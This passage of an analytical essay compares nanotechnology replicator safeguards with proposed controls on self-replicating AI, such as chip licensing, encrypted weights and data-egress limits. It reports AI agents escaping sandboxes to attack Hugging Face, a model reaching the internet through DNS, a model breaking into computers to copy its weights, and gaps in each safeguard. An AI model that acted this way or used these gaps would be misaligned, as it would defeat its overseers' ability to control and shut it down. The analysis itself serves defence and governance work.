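Dependence on a provider also has practical drawbacks. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a customer 10,000 kilometres away waits at least a tenth of a second for each answer. That delay hardly matters in office work, where an agent that takes 500 steps loses 50 seconds, but it rules out remote control of a car in traffic. A service that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and all its customers lose access at once. The provider's computers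 normally have to decrypt customers' data to process it, so a hospital must trust the provider with its records. The provider also decides who may use the model and on what terms. Each of these drawbacks gives some customers a reason to run a model themselves, which ends their dependence on a provider.

### Weights that open only on approved hardware

A developer can also send the weights out but make them useless on the wrong computer. This relies on two techniques. Confidential computing means that a processor keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected area, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Remote attestation means that a chip proves over a network what it is and what software it is running. Together they could work like this:

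1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. The developer distributes the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on its own server.
3. A machine that is to run the model sends the server a statement, signed with the chip's secret key, that identifies the chip and includes a short number computed from its software.
4. The server compares the statement with a list of approved chips and software. If it matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can read.
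5. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected area and runs the model.

The decryption key, a short number, serves the same purpose as the checksum that Freitas and Merkle proposed as an activation key. Someone who steals the encrypted file without the key cannot use it, just as someone who steals a flask of diamond assemblers cannot make them replicate without tin.

Decryption keys differ from vitamins in a way that matters a great deal for self-replication, because decrypting a model does not use up the key. Each new diamond box used up a few vitamin molecules, so a limited stock capped the population. If the approved list covers 10,000 machines, the server will unlock the model on all of them unless the developer also limits the number of copies. A server that gave out only ten keys a day would work like a laboratory that hands out ten vitamin parts a day, and the number of running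 copies could not grow exponentially. Proposals for hardware-bound weights usually aim to prevent theft, for which the approved list is enough.

Withholding the key prevents new copies but leaves existing ones running, as does withholding a vitamin part (one that a machine needs to copy itself but cannot make). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) treats the fact that existing copies keep running as an advantage in some cases. A leading developer could place its model on sealed devices in another country, giving that country private and irrevocable use of it, and be confident that nobody there could copy the model or remove its safeguards. Users would have more privacy than if the developer hosted the model, but the developer would lose the power to switch it off.

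*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already contain much of the necessary technology. Google, for example, used on-chip features to check remotely that nobody had compromised the chips in its data centres. According to a Wired article that CNAS (2024) excerpted, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, and the start-up Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model in a November 2023 demonstration.

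Large models were harder to protect because confidential computing did not yet work across several AI accelerators at once, as Petrie and colleagues noted in April 2025, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. A trillion-parameter model needs eight accelerators, so the limitation excluded the models most worth protecting. Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, now offer cryptographic attestation that the parts are genuine and correctly configured, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). This attestation provides only the proof of identity in step 3 of the scheme.

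The components are also weaker than the scheme requires. CNAS warned that manufacturers do not usually design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still listed robust protection against tampering as an open challenge. Petrie and colleagues would seal each chip in an enclosure that wipes its secrets if tampered with. They are confident that some version can be built, but expect early ones to compromise on security. A single failure would permanently undo the protection, since a decrypted copy of the weights is an ordinary, unprotected file.

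### Chips that need a renewed licence

CNAS and the research organisation RAND brought the idea of expiring chips into AI policy in 2024. CNAS proposed a hardened security module on every data-centre AI chip, which would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware (the built-in software that controls it) and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. Kulp and colleagues at RAND called a similar mechanism offline licensing. CNAS thought the most promising early use was against smuggling, because a chip diverted to a forbidden country would stop working when its licence ran out.

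*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) set out a version for existing chips. A licence is a signed message that gives one chip an allowance of work. The chip counts what it does and halts when it passes the allowance. The goal was a design that could be ready within a year, ideally as a firmware update for chips already sold. Firmware has few points of failure, which is a drawback here, because a skilled attacker with physical access may need to defeat only one of them. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposed thousands of small security blocks spread through each chip. Each block would work as follows:

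1. It produces a random number.
2. The chip's owner passes the number to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Every operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops an essential circuit, such as a switch that routes data.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

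The random number prevents the replay that a thief could have used on the diamond boxes. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years, would use up about 3.7 × 10^13 licences. With random numbers of 128 bits, the chance that a new one matches any of those is

3.7 × 10^13 ÷ 2^128 ≈ 10^-25

so an old licence is worthless. The allowance also avoids the broken clock that could defeat a termination date, because the block counts operations instead of days. It returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so nobody can stockpile permission on chips in a warehouse.

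The chip stops running when it no longer receives a signal, like the robots in BattleBots. Petrie and colleagues argue that this is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block any command to stop.

Petrie suggests that each licence last for days, so that a data centre with a broken connection can keep running until someone restores the connection or brings new licences by satellite link or on a storage device. But a three-day licence would let an unwanted copy keep running for up to three days, long enough to send a terabyte of weights to other machines about 32 times over a one-gigabit connection. The licence would not prevent this, because it limits only how long a copy runs on licensed chips.

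*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes chips that shut down or run at reduced capacity when their licence expires, until the owner gets a new one. Petrie and colleagues suggest a permanent minimum capacity, a "bill of rights" for chip owners. A chip without a licence could still work in a small cluster with little bandwidth to the outside, or run models that the authorities had signed as safe. This protects owners against an abusive regulator, but it also leaves an opening for self-replicating AI. A model of 122 billion parameters fits on one accelerator, so a minimum generous enough to be useful to a small business could also keep a copy of such a model running. The authorities couldn't easily correct a mistake in setting the minimum, because it is meant to be irrevocable.

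Most of these designs are meant to restrict people. An AI system that breaks into a properly licensed server runs under the owner's licence, and the security blocks cannot distinguish its work from the owner's. To stop it, the authoriser would have to learn which chips it was using and withhold their licences, which would also stop the owner's legitimate work. That is tolerable for one rented cluster, but if copies had spread to the machines of several thousand owners, all of them would lose the use of their computers. Petrie and colleagues describe licences for particular actions, such as one named training run. These could separate one job from another, but only if the chip can recognise the job from the computation itself.

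In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. Ansari classed on-chip metering, which licences of this kind depend on, as "requires R&D" and cites a judgment that no functional prototypes existed. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, and a designer could add a limit that depends on a licence. However, engineers built those counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent. A single supervising processor in a sealed case would be easier to harden, but it would create a single point of failure and reduce speed by an unknown amount, since all data would have to pass through it.

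CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could do the necessary work in 18 months to four years. Ansari still used that estimate in 2026, and allowed another four years for the new kind of chip to become widespread. On these estimates, if firms started in January 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Zhou and Freeman think small AI replicators might be possible soon after the end of 2026.

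### Tracking in place of expiry

US law is moving toward a milder requirement. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would let exporters send advanced AI chips abroad only with some means of tracking where the chips are or checking that they are still in stock. The US Commerce Department would write the rules. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but this one was not yet law.

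The requirement may turn out to be loose. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes a version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism" and gives the department up to a year to act. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspectors should arrive at random, as nuclear inspectors can, because an owner with notice could move the evidence. This objection is sound, though the final text may differ.

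The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

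On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, but did not say when the requirement would begin. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software was already monitoring more than 100,000 data-centre chips. A program on each server sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs. The program cannot change anything on the server.

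Tracking a chip's location does not make the chip depend on anyone else to run. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* that Nvidia, when introducing the software, stressed that it had no "kill switch". TecnoAndroid adds that knowing where a chip is does not establish who is using it. An AI system could rent a server in an approved country without moving any chip. Tracking would be useful mainly as groundwork for licensing, because an authoriser would need to know which chips existed and who had them before it could withhold a licence.

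### Expiring logins, spending limits and identity checks

Ordinary computer security already includes cheaper versions of the termination date. Cloud companies can issue login credentials that expire after minutes or hours, and account holders can cap their spending. A spending cap works like a stock of vitamin parts. At $24 an hour for a trillion-parameter copy, a $500 budget pays for one copy for about 21 hours or ten copies for about two hours, so the system gets no more total running time by copying itself faster.

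An expiring login is weaker, because it stops a stolen credential from opening new machines but does not necessarily shut down a program that is already running. It also protects only against the theft of credentials that are set to expire. The login tokens that agents found in public before the Hugging Face attack would have been useless to them if the tokens had expired. Neither measure has any effect on a computer whose owner has not adopted it, and an intruder does not pay for the computing time it uses.

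An AI system that pays for its own computing power also has to be a customer of the company that supplies it. Ansari describes "know your customer" rules, under which cloud companies verify who is renting large amounts of computing power, who owns the business and what it plans to do. An American executive order of October 2023 imposed identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari rates the checks as feasible in the near term. However, a customer turned away by one company can go to another, or divide the work among several. The checks would also apply mostly to large purchases, while one server is enough to run a copy of the model.

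### Dividing a model or its keys

One chain drove every winch in the diamond box, so an arm that broke off was useless. The nearest AI equivalent would be to split a model between two organisations. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a set of numbers to the next. One organisation could hold the first half of the layers and the other the second half. Neither could run the model alone, and nor could a thief who stole from only one of them.

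Dividing the work is technically familiar, since providers already spread large models over several accelerators. The main difficulty with putting the parts in different buildings is speed. A model writes one token at a time, usually part of a word, and every token has to pass through all the layers. If the two organisations are 2,000 kilometres apart, each token takes an extra 20 milliseconds for the round trip, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 20 seconds longer. A customer at the same distance from an undivided model would wait the 20 milliseconds only once or twice. The divided model would also stop working whenever either organisation had an outage. Two services that each work 99.9 percent of the time would together be down for about 17 hours a year, unless their failures coincided.

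Dividing models in this way as a safeguard remains a proposal, but dividing the authority over them is much easier and more common. Anthropic lists two-party authorisation among the security measures that protect its weights, so no employee should be able to access them alone. Petrie recommends a quorum for the keys that sign chip licences, so that several independent parties must cooperate to use them.

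The size of the quorum determines which failure is more likely. Suppose five organisations each hold a share of a key. On any given day, each has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable and, separately, a 5 percent chance of having lost its share to the same thief.

| Shares needed | Chance that the thief can use the key | Chance that the owners cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
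| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

A single organisation with the whole key would have a 5 percent chance of each failure, so the middle rule makes each about forty times less likely. As with the nanotechnologists' dozens of safeguards, the calculation assumes that failures are independent. If all five organisations used the same faulty security product, the figures would be of little use.

Splitting a model's weights between two organisations protects them better than splitting the decryption key among several parties. Once enough key holders have agreed and a machine has decrypted the weights, the whole model is in one place. If the weights themselves are split, they are never all in one place, so an AI system running on them would have to get into both organisations' systems to make a complete copy.

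### Limits on outgoing data

Nanotechnologists had no equivalent of this safeguard, because a replicator's plan was too small to slow down. The plan for the diamond box takes up about six megabytes, and a connection limited to one megabyte a second would pass it in six seconds. The weights of a leading AI model can be hundreds of thousands of times as large. If the file is two terabytes, the same connection needs

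2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 23 days

The protection shrinks in proportion to the file.

| File | Time at one megabyte a second |
|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 23 days |
| 1 terabyte | 12 days |
| 122 gigabytes (122 billion weights at 8 bits) | 34 hours |
| 9 gigabytes (9 billion weights at 8 bits) | 2.5 hours |

Storing each weight in fewer bits shortens copying times further. The limit only has to make copying slower than the defenders' response. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents nine days after it began. In that time, someone removing a two-terabyte file at one megabyte a second would have copied less than 40 percent of it. At ten megabytes a second, they would have finished on the third day.

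*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The limits were part of AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections in the company's policy whose security measures are meant to keep model weights from non-state attackers. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is taking the weights. The company expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise deeply compromised its systems, which implies that they were not yet that low in 2025. It also found that setting limits forced it to learn where its data was going, which improved its ability to detect and respond to other problems.

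Any limit on outgoing data has to leave room for legitimate traffic. A service that sends out a million answers an hour, at 4,000 bytes each, already transmits 1.1 megabytes a second, and popular services send far more. A developer therefore can't put one low limit on a whole data centre. It has to separate the machines that hold the weights, restrict what they send, and also monitor the data centre's total outgoing traffic. These restrictions will inconvenience researchers who move large files for ordinary reasons, and every exception they obtain weakens the protection.

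Limits on outgoing data also slow only the copying of a model to outside computers. A system that stays inside the company can run for as long as it goes unnoticed. The limits don't help at all if the developer has published the model's weights.

### Who would hold the switch

Safeguards that could shut down an AI system would also let whoever controls them shut down other people's computers. Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide scheme for controlling computing power "would have significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, or having the chips only verify what owners do, without enforcing anything. Verification alone would give governments no new power to coerce, but it could not shut a system down.

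CNAS (2024) makes a related distinction in a later piece on hardware mechanisms. Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, protects the customer and allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run. The piece contrasts it with a design from the National Security Agency. The agency's best-known effort of this kind was the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip for telephones. Two government agencies would each have held half of every chip's key, so that officials with legal authority could decrypt calls. The public did not trust this split control because both halves belonged to the same government.

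Foreign buyers would have the same objection to a licence that an American regulator could refuse to renew, and Ansari counts sovereignty among the main threats to control through hardware. That may be why Nvidia quickly denied that its tracking software contained a kill switch. Even the current rules have commercial costs. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring export licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a computer supplier with a hub in Malaysia, supported the aim but told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

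A remote off-switch also creates risks. Petrie warns that destroying every licensing key would permanently stop all the chips, and recommends keeping backups in several places. A fault in the licensing service could do temporary damage on the same scale. Petrie's chips would resume work when a new licence arrived, whereas the restricted nanofactories that Phoenix and Treder proposed would have permanently disabled themselves after losing their connection. An attacker might also try to use the blocks to shut down chips that their owners were entitled to use, and preventing this is one of Petrie's design goals.

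Other critics doubt that the expensive safeguards would cover the right machines. Petrie and colleagues accept that determined people will always find some computing power outside the scheme, and that the scheme could govern only the largest and most demanding AI work. Chips already sold would also stay outside it unless a firmware update could reach them. Zhou and Freeman's tests involved smart ovens and TV boxes, which no proposal would license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the sealed devices with supervising processors "conceptual" and recommends working on simpler steps at the same time, including offline licensing and chips that operate only in fixed groups.

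Ansari responds to some of these problems by proposing that a treaty rely on hardware that shows evidence of tampering, combined with inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, rather than on chips that can resist every attack. But inspectors could check only the chips they knew about, and Petrie and colleagues point out that a state able to make its own chips could leave the scheme by making unrestricted ones. For now, a small number of firms and allied countries produce the most advanced chips and could build the requirement into all of them. Ansari expects that concentration to weaken over roughly the same years that engineers would need to develop the hardware.

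## Whether the nanotechnology norm could hold for AI

In March 2024 AI researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of talks between Chinese and Western scientists, and agreed on a rule much like the central rule of the Foresight Guidelines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

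### The red lines

The Beijing rule requires human assistance as well as approval. If it required only approval, a system could ask permission and then do everything itself. Because it also requires assistance, people must supply something, as they would for the replicators that Jacobstein called non autonomous. An AI system would also break the rule by building another of similar or greater ability without people's approval and help, even if it never copied its own weights.

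Like the Foresight drafters, the signatories wrote a rule about ability rather than conduct, so a developer can break it without noticing. Palisade's researchers told a Qwen model to replicate, but once it had started, it broke into computers and installed its weights on them without further help. The instruction might count as the human approval the rule requires, but hardly as the assistance it also requires. On a strict reading, a model that anyone can download had the prohibited ability by May 2026, a little over two years after the signatories agreed to the rule.

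The signatories asked governments to register powerful models and to close global markets to countries whose rules did not meet a common standard. Closing markets would be a real sanction, which Foresight never had. The signatories also wanted developers to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, whereas Foresight's scorecards let companies grade themselves. Chinese officials who met the scientists were enthusiastic about the statement, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but no government has adopted its replication rule as law.

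The Global Call for AI Red Lines took the idea to the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers do not endorse any particular line, but their examples include a ban on self-replication without human authorisation and a "termination principle" that would prohibit developing any system people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

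A call for red lines is easier to sign when it doesn't specify them. One signatory is Z.ai, the Chinese company whose GLM-5.2 model completed the whole process in Zhou and Freeman's simplified tests of spreading between devices. Z.ai broke no promise, because the call contains none about replication. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, also signed. Foresight never attracted comparable support from people in a position to build the machines its guidelines prohibited.

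The organisers hoped that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, would agree on a list of red lines. *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, published by the UN information service UNRIC, describes the Secretary-General's appeal for an agreement that puts safety first. No binding agreement seems to have followed by early December.

### How company commitments changed

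AI companies set a definite line on replication, then softened it. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to tests of what a model can do, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one test was whether a model showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability". In October 2024 the company replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint". The old threshold would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically, but the checkpoint only prompts more testing and faster preparation. A critic in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* asked why Anthropic had moved the automatic trigger to AI research ability, which the critic considered much more dangerous.

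OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had previously counted replication as part of a category called Model Autonomy. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates Tracked Categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards, from Research Categories, which OpenAI studies in case they become urgent. OpenAI put "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" among the Research Categories because it thought it did not yet understand the threat well enough. The only response the framework lists is to make replication a Tracked Category.

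Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) set an alert level for a model that could rent hardware and keep additional copies of itself running. The September 2025 version has no such level and concentrates on automated AI research, among other risks. DeepMind was one of twelve companies that had published such policies by then, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

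All three companies weakened or dropped their replication thresholds while models were getting much better at replicating in AISI's tests. One defence of the companies is that replication matters mainly in combination with other abilities. OpenAI's definition covers only harm that a model could do without the abilities OpenAI already tracks, so a model that spread by hacking would come under its much stricter cybersecurity rules. At the highest cybersecurity level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. These rules cover part of the risk, but not a model that paid for its own servers and so did not need to hack anything. The argument that nobody understood the threat well enough is also weaker than it was in 2025, because researchers outside OpenAI have now published working tests.

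The promises to stop have also changed. Anthropic (2026) described its policy as voluntary when it introduced version 3.0 on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

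These clauses address the problem behind Foresight's 99.99 percent argument, that people who ignore a rule may gain an advantage over those who follow it. The Foresight drafters used that argument against a ban, but AI companies have had to apply it to their own promises. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord commits rivals to the same measures, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

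Around the beginning of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI said it would rather forgo superintelligence than risk losing control over humanity's future. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits, and the first test it suggests is whether people can monitor a model, not whether the model can copy itself.

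### Published lessons from nanotechnology

Few people have drawn lessons for AI from nanotechnology. In *Navigating advanced technology transitions* (2023), a commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*, Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley argued that nanotechnology had benefited from early discussions among scientists, companies, regulators and the public, and that AI developers should involve a similarly wide range of people. Their lesson comes from the nanotechnology that companies actually developed, including particles and coatings, where testing a product could settle a disagreement.

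In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler challenged the assumption that advanced AI must take the form of a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. He expected developers to build many AI services, each with a limited task, and thought these services could automate even AI research without any of them having to improve itself. The argument is similar in structure to the one about replicators in his 2004 paper with Phoenix on fixed factories. He acknowledged that people could use AI services to build dangerous agents.

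Neither work discusses the Foresight Guidelines. The Global Call's organisers also leave them out of their list of precedents, which includes the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning. Any lesson the Guidelines hold for AI therefore has to be inferred from the two histories.

### Rules before and after the technology

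The Foresight drafters wrote rules for machines that experts expected in about fifteen years and that still do not exist. AI developers had working models when they wrote theirs, but those models could not yet copy themselves without a lot of help. The Global Call cites a 2024 forecast in which experts thought AI systems might be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. The AI developers thus had a few years to prepare, while the Foresight drafters had decades.

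A norm is easier to turn into law when the technology it covers exists. The Foresight drafters hoped that their guidelines would eventually become specific enough to enforce, but they never did. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It treats loss of control as a category of risk, and its most dangerous tier includes a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". That fairly describes what a replicator would do, although OpenAI doesn't use the word and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

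AI companies have also had to give up time and computing power for restraint. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also estimated that monitoring its models adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work. Anthropic delayed the early training of new advanced models by six weeks. The Guidelines required no comparable sacrifice from any company, and only one company is known to have endorsed them.

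The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic are the best available evidence that AI companies might honour a norm that puts them at a disadvantage. However, OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and because a new model, Astra, might have reached its highest cybersecurity level. Anthropic said its delay was unrelated to any security incident. Neither company was responding to a model that had crossed a threshold for self-replication. OpenAI also complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

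### Where a copy could live

A molecular replicator would have needed a new kind of chemistry to survive outdoors, so Freitas did not expect gray goo to arise by accident. AI systems need no such invention, because the computers that run them already exist and are connected to the internet. Zhou and Freeman tested how models might spread to poorly secured devices already in people's homes.

The most reassuring argument in the nanotechnology debate, that a dependent machine was extremely unlikely to become autonomous by accident, does not carry over to AI. A model's weights are already complete and correct, and software that runs them is free to download. To become independent, a hosted model needs only access to the weights file and to another computer, and people give away access to both by mistake.

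The environment is also easier to control than the biosphere, though, because people own every computer and pay for its electricity. A copy on a rented server stops when the provider cancels the account. People could also update or replace a badly secured device so that the replicator could no longer run on it, whereas Freitas's defenders could not have removed the biosphere. But a TV box may run for years without an update, and its owner may not know that anything is wrong.

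### Weights and plans

Merkle made his constructors safe by keeping their instructions outside them. They were still useful because they could carry out whatever instructions they received. An AI model can't be separated from its instructions this way, because the weights are both the instructions and the machine that carries them out. A developer can keep the weights from customers, but that safeguard depends entirely on where the file is, and it fails if the file leaks even once.

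An agent is a partial exception, since it can act on a customer's computer while the weights stay with the provider. But even when the weights are private, others can copy some of the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes people who collect a model's answers without permission and train another model on them. With enough answers, the second model can learn to do similar work without the first model's safeguards.

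The most valuable training material is the model's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users. In the company's tests, attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0 percent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with its new ones. Anyone who pays can still get the ordinary answers. Training a new model on them, a form of distillation, takes far more computing power than copying a file, so it is a slow way for an AI system to reproduce. Distillation would still count as replication under the Beijing statement if the new model were as capable as the original.

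### Openly released weights

Controls on hosted models do not affect models whose developers have published the weights. AISI estimated that these open models were four to eight months behind the best closed models. If that estimate still holds, a rule that keeps the most capable models on their developers' computers would keep any particular ability out of open models for at most four to eight months, unless the developers of open models agree to hold something back. At that lag, an open model should match Claude Opus 4.6's results in Palisade's break-in tests of May 2026 between September 2026 and January 2027.

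A delay of a few months can be useful to defenders. In its October 2026 proposals to governments, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes the present as a brief period in which defenders may have an advantage, and asks for help fixing insecure software before the most dangerous abilities spread. Defenders would have to repeat this work for each new generation of models. In nanotechnology, by contrast, a norm that delayed the first free-ranging replicator by six months would have achieved very little, because nobody had built defences that could benefit from the extra time.

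Publishing a model is also irreversible. The scientists of the International Dialogues recommended that crossing a red line should lead to the immediate shutdown of a system "including all copies", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI needed days to find every running version of its research model, although it owned every computer involved. Nobody has a list of the computers running a published model.

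Under the Foresight guidelines, the tools for developing nanotechnology were to go only to responsible people whenever possible. Freitas foresaw the danger that an expert would publish a design and somebody careless would use it, but that required many people to have a general-purpose assembler. The AI equivalent requires only an ordinary server, and companies publish the designs as part of their business.

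Publishing a model's weights lets customers run it on private data and keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms. Independent researchers also need weights, as Palisade did for its tests of self-copying, so a ban on all open releases would make it harder for outsiders to find out how close models are to replicating. A narrower rule would require developers to test for replication before they publish, since they can't withdraw a model afterwards. The Beijing signatories' demand for proof from developers amounts to such a rule. But after a model passes, anyone with the weights can make it more capable with further training or better software.

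### Whether dependence pays

Phoenix and Drexler argued that nobody would want a free-standing replicator because a factory would make the same products with less machinery. Hosted AI has a similar advantage, because one server can work for many customers at once. If the $24-an-hour server for a trillion-parameter model can run 100 agents at once, a provider with many customers might keep 60 of them busy on average, at a cost of 40 cents per agent-hour. It might charge three times that, $1.20, to cover everything else.

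| Agents busy on average, day and night | Cost per agent-hour on the customer's own server | Hosted price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24.00 | $1.20 |
| 5 | $4.80 | $1.20 |
| 20 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| 60 | $0.40 | $1.20 |

On these assumptions, a customer saves money by renting a server only if it keeps more than 20 agents busy day and night. A company whose agents all work the same 40 hours a week would need more than 84. Most customers are too small for this, so they have a commercial reason to accept dependence on a provider.

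The same arithmetic works against an AI system that tries to earn enough to pay for its own computing power. If it does one job at a time on its own server, it must earn $24 an hour, while a hosted agent does the same work for $1.20. At the hosted price, it would need 20 paid jobs at all times to cover its rent. This is an obstacle to a replicator that pays for its computing power, but it doesn't stop one that steals it.

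The analogy fails at an earlier step of Phoenix and Drexler's argument. They assumed that each ability a free-ranging replicator needs would take extra machinery, which nobody who only wanted products would pay for. In AI, one general-purpose model has many abilities at no extra cost. Companies want agents that can rent a server, install software, find out why a program crashed and restart it, because this is routine work for a system administrator. An agent that can do all of that reliably can also do much of what it takes to copy itself, so customers pay for these skills even if they only want the routine work done.

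Some customers will also pay extra for independence from a provider. Large companies and governments, which have the most work for models to do, can often save money by running their own. Drexler's 2019 prediction was about half right. Companies mostly sell AI as a service, as he expected, but the service is increasingly a general-purpose agent that works for hours without supervision. Hosting makes economic sense for most customers, but a norm also has to cover those who run their own models, because a single copy outside anyone's control would be enough to start replicating.

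### Systems that can act against a safeguard

The Foresight drafters had to consider accidents and deliberate abuse by people. A machine made of diamond would not try to get around its dependence on vitamins. AI systems can work against a safeguard without anyone intending it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they left their sandboxes. In September 2026 another OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The Beijing signatories foresaw this problem and included a red line on deception, which has no equivalent in the Guidelines. Under it, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or ability to cross the other lines.

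This changes the arithmetic of rare failures. Foresight's argument against near-perfect bans looked weak because few people would have the skill to try breaking one. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a single test. If 20,000 of them each made one independent attempt to get past a safeguard, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would get through is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 0.86

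Not all the agents in that test tried to escape. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts would not be independent. They can also share what works, as the agents on the message board did. The calculation shows only that a safeguard adequate against people may not be enough against a large population of agents.

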